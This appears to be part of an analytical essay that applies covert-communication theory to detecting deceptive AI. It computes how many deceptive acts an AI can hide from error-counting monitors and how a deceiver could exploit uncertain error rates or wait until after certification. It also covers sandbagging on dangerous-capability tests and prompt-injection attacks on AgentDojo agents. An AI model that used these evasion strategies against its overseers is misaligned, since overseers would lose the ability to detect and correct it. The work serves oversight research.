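### When more than the square root can hide

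That version also shows how the law can fail. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to *n* if the transmitter can send a mixture of symbols that gives the warden exactly the same distribution of outputs as silence. Otherwise, it can grow only as √*n*.

A deceiver can achieve the equivalent of such a mixture against an overseer who counts errors by making fewer honest mistakes than the overseer expects, which requires it to be more capable than the overseer thinks. If it makes honest mistakes in 1% of interactions while the overseer expects 2%, it can deceive in another 1%. Over a million interactions, that allows 10,000 deceptive acts while the total error rate stays at the expected 2%.

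Sorting errors by kind makes it harder for a deceiver to replace honest mistakes with deceptive acts, because each kind of error must occur at its honest rate. If the honest error rate is 2% and only a tenth of honest mistakes would serve the suspected aim, errors of that kind should appear in 0.2% of interactions. A deceiver whose deceptive acts all serve the aim could then hide at most 2,000 of them in a million interactions, and only if it made no honest mistakes of that kind.

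A deceiver can also hide more when the overseer is unsure of the honest error rate. Bouette and colleagues note that the square-root law may not hold if the eavesdropper is unsure how the noise is distributed. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in which a jammer helps Alice by adding noise, and the number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to *n*. Similarly, if an overseer can't tell whether honest agents err in 2% or 2.1% of interactions, a deceiver can hide about 1,000 acts in a million instead of 28. Nobody knows a language model's honest error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the square-root limit understates how much a deceiver can hide.

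An overseer can predict some of the variation in honest mistakes and remove it. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a warden, Willie, who knows everything he could physically find out about the public signals around him and subtracts his best estimate of them. The covert sender, Alice, can hide only in the noise that remains. The result requires Willie to know how strong this remaining noise is, so it doesn't cover the lasting uncertainty that most overseers face.

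An overseer can subtract the predictable part of the errors by adjusting for task difficulty. When 16% of tasks are hard, this adjustment lowers the number of acts a deceiver can hide among a million tasks from 28 to about 15, if the acts fall evenly on easy and hard tasks. But a deceiver can choose where to act. Ahmadi and colleagues find that Alice does best by using more power where the remaining noise is stronger. The equivalent calculation for the deceiver gives about 27 acts, so the adjustment hardly helps against deliberate acts. It helps much more against involuntary slips, because the deceiver can't decide where they fall.

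### What the deceiver has to know

To stay within the limit, the deceiver needs a rough idea of the honest error rate. A moderate mistake doesn't matter much, because the limit grows only with the square root of that rate. If the true rate were 2% and the deceiver thought it was 5%, it would commit 44 deceptive acts in a million interactions instead of 28, and the sum of the overseer's error rates would still be at least 0.84.

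The deceiver needs to know what the overseer records, but not which statistical test the overseer uses, since the bound covers every test on the same record. Suppose the deceiver plans for an overseer who only counts errors, and commits 28 deceptive acts. If all 28 have a feature that only one honest mistake in a thousand has, an overseer who records that feature will see about 48 errors with it on average instead of 20. That difference is enough to keep the rates of false accusations and missed deception both below 1%. A deceiver that doesn't know which features the overseer examines can't be sure that even a few dozen acts will stay hidden.

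### A monitor that caps the excess

The square-root limit describes how much a deceiver can hide from any test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, instead asks how much a particular monitor is guaranteed to catch. Singh's adversary is an outside attacker who can tamper with what an AI system sees, so the system itself need not be deceptive. The mathematics also applies to a deceptive system because it depends only on the number of bad events.

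The monitor splits its stake over many possible event rates above a reference rate *p₀* and shuts the system down permanently when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate. Over *H* planned interactions, the number of events above the expected *p₀H* can never exceed

√(½*H*(ln(*H*/α) + (1 − *p₀*)/(4*p₀*))) + 1

This holds whatever the adversary does, even if it can see the monitor's current stake. In the running example, with a million interactions and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives about 3,900 excess errors. The formula is loose when errors are rare, and a direct calculation for the same monitor gives about 700. If nobody stopped it, a deceiver with an error rate one percentage point above the honest rate would commit 10,000 excess errors in a million interactions.

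The cap applies to errors above the reference rate. If the true honest rate were 1.9% and the overseer used 2% as the reference, another 1,000 acts could go unnoticed.

A monitor built for a single alternative rate gives no such guarantee, and Singh proves that the expected excess can then grow in proportion to *H*. In the running example, a test built for a 3% error rate usually misses a deceiver whose error rate is 2.2%, which can commit 2,000 deceptive acts in a million interactions.

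Singh also tried both monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an AI agent does simulated tasks such as banking while someone plants malicious instructions in the data it reads. Over 24 tasks, an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its stake caused an average of 12 security violations without monitoring, 4.71 with the monitor built for one rate and 3.81 with the monitor that split its stake. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. But the monitor that split its stake shut down 45 of the 48 attacked runs, so the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Violations per task therefore fell proportionally less than the total, from 0.50 to 0.31.

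### The detection game

If each side knows what the other wants, choosing how often to deceive becomes a game. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a version in which a monitor expects outputs from a known reference model, but an agent may secretly deploy a modified one. The agent collects a reward for each response until the monitor raises an alarm, which ends the deployment. The monitor wants to stop a modified model as soon as possible while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α.

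Any such test that is certain to catch the agent eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / *D*

responses, where *D* is the relative entropy per response between the modified model and the reference. The agent's total reward is about this number times its average reward per response. Since α is the same whatever the agent does, the agent does best by maximising

average reward per response / *D*

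This is the reward per unit of evidence that it gives away. The best policy turns out to be a reweighted version of the reference model, where the probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is proportional to

reference probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Here *r* is the reward, and β is the highest reward per unit of relative entropy that any policy can achieve. Developers use the same formula when they train a model to earn more reward without drifting too far from the original, but they usually choose β by trial and error. The monitor's best reply is Wald's test of the reference model against this policy. When α is small, neither side can then do better, at least approximately, by changing its strategy alone.

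A simple case shows what the agent is trading off. Suppose each deceptive act is worth *g* to the agent and each interaction costs it *c*, perhaps because it would rather be doing something else. With a small excess *s*, the ratio to maximise is

(*gs* − *c*) × 2*h*(1 − *h*) / *s*²

which is highest when *s* = 2*c*/*g*. The agent breaks even at an excess of *c*/*g*, so it should deceive at about twice that rate. If it breaks even at half a percentage point, it should choose an excess of about one point, as in the running example. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, it then lasts about 2,080 interactions and commits about 21 acts. An agent that breaks even at a quarter of a point should deceive half as often. It lasts almost four times as long and commits nearly twice as many acts.

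If the deceiver loses nothing by waiting, *c* is zero and the ratio keeps rising as *s* shrinks. No rate is best, because a slower deceiver always commits more acts before the monitor catches it. Harris and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent loses reward, on average, if it behaves just like the reference. Their agent also keeps one policy throughout, so the monitor always catches it eventually. A deceiver at the square-root limit has no such loss and can keep reducing its rate.

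The experiments rewarded the length of a response, not deception. The motivating example was a company that charges by the word and secretly trains a model to be more long-winded. Every prompt was "Once upon a time". The agent and the monitor each worked out a best policy independently, and the monitor tested for its own version because it couldn't see the agent's. The table gives the average number of responses before an alarm, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, which was meant to stay within 5%. The margin is how much reward the agent loses per response if it leaves the model unchanged.

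| Model and margin | Test built on the agent's actual policy | Test built on the monitor's own version | Test split over a grid of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

On the Llama model, a monitor given the agent's goal caught it faster than one that split its stake over many policies. The agent also went undetected for longer when its margin was smaller, as the simple case predicts. Splitting a stake should keep the bet fair, so the split test's false-alarm rates are surprisingly high, though each comes from only 100 runs.

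These tests needed only a few responses because each response contains many words, and the monitor had the true reference model and could calculate the exact probability of every word under both models. An overseer looking for deception usually has neither an honest version of the model to compare with nor a precise idea of the model's goals.

### Deliberate failure in a test of 50 tasks

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* analyzes a game in which an agent faces 50 tasks that measure dangerous abilities. A higher score means a more dangerous answer. On each task, the agent chooses among five actions with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent aims for high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a threshold. If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for a further period. The researchers calculated this agent's best strategy and compared its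 scores with those of a harmless agent that always takes the lowest-scoring action. They simulated 10,000 records of each kind of agent for every setting.

With a lenient threshold of 500 points, a likelihood-ratio test told deception from honest error almost perfectly, even when the later period lasted 10²⁰⁰ steps. With the strictest threshold, 100 points, the test became almost useless once the later period was long enough. It is unclear how long that is, because the paper says both that the test does reasonably well with a period of 100 steps and that it is almost useless at that length.

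Much of this result probably comes from the last few tasks. An answer can score at most 90, so an agent with 120 points and four tasks left can't reach the threshold of 500. It can take the most dangerous action four times without risk, and the best strategy in this game is to do so. A harmless agent would hardly ever produce four such scores in a row. With a threshold of 100, the agent can take that action safely only if it reaches the last task with no points. An agent that had played harmless until then would do so about 8% of the time.

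The strictest threshold would make deliberate failure harder to detect, and it would also be a poor safety test. Under the paper's score probabilities, about 55% of harmless agents would reach 100 points, fail the test and be shut down.

The researchers suggest that evaluators keep the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it might have later. They also acknowledge that their agent responds only to the threshold. An agent that knew about the likelihood-ratio test might hide its ability in more sophisticated ways, and the test might then no longer work well. Harris and colleagues study a more demanding game, in which the agent does take the monitor's test into account.

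### An agent that waits for a single act

A deceiver could also behave exactly like an honest agent until one moment. Every observation before that moment has a likelihood ratio of 1, so these observations provide no evidence for or against deception, however many there are.

Singh uses this idea to calculate how much harm a test can let through when nobody checks the system afterwards. Suppose an evaluator would certify an untampered system after *S₀* trials, and an attacker stays inactive until then. The attacked system receives its certificate at exactly the same time. If the attacker then causes an event with probability *v* in each of the remaining trials, the expected number of events over *n* trials is

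*v* × (the average number of trials left after certification)

In the running example, a deceiver could behave honestly until Wald's test cleared it. If the overseer then stopped checking, and the deceiver deceived in 1% of the rest of a million interactions, it would deceive about 9,900 times. Singh compares this with cars built to meet emissions limits only during official tests.

A stricter test doesn't remove the problem. In one of the simulated robot tasks that Singh studied, ruling out a rise of one percentage point over an event rate of 45% would take about 23,000 trials, but the planned assessment had only 40. Even after 23,000 trials, an attacker could wait until the system was certified before attacking.

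In another robot task, the evaluator issued a certificate after three trials without an event, and the attacker then caused the robots to come too close together in 34 of the 36 usable trials that followed. The certificate was easy to get because it ruled out only event rates of 88% or more. On AgentDojo, Singh continued each of 48 certified records both with and without an attack. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 tasks without it.

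The attacker may not need to see the certificate. In a further experiment, a language model instructed to cause violations received only an unreliable hint before each task about whether the assessment was still running. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, the averages still differed, at 14% and 49%, because the model could guess from how much time had passed. The experiment shows that a model can work out when to act if someone tells it to, but it isn't evidence that models do so unprompted.

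Continued monitoring helps if the deceiver acts repeatedly, because a procedure such as CUSUM can detect the change. It helps little against a deceiver that acts only once. Even if the overseer notices the act, it is one recorded error among thousands and adds at most 0.405 nats of evidence, unless it looks far more suspicious than an ordinary mistake.

The square-root rule therefore limits the number of deceptive acts, but it limits the total harm only if each act does little harm. 28 acts in a million interactions are a minor nuisance if each wastes an hour of someone's time, but a single act that hands a company's passwords to an outsider may be all the deceiver wanted.

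A long record also can't rule out a deceiver that behaves honestly until one decisive act. Suppose an overseer starts with a 0.1% probability that an agent is this kind of deceiver and a 1% probability that it slips once in a hundred interactions. After many thousands of interactions at the honest error rate, the probability that it slips once in a hundred interactions falls almost to zero, but the probability that it is waiting for a decisive act stays at 0.1%.
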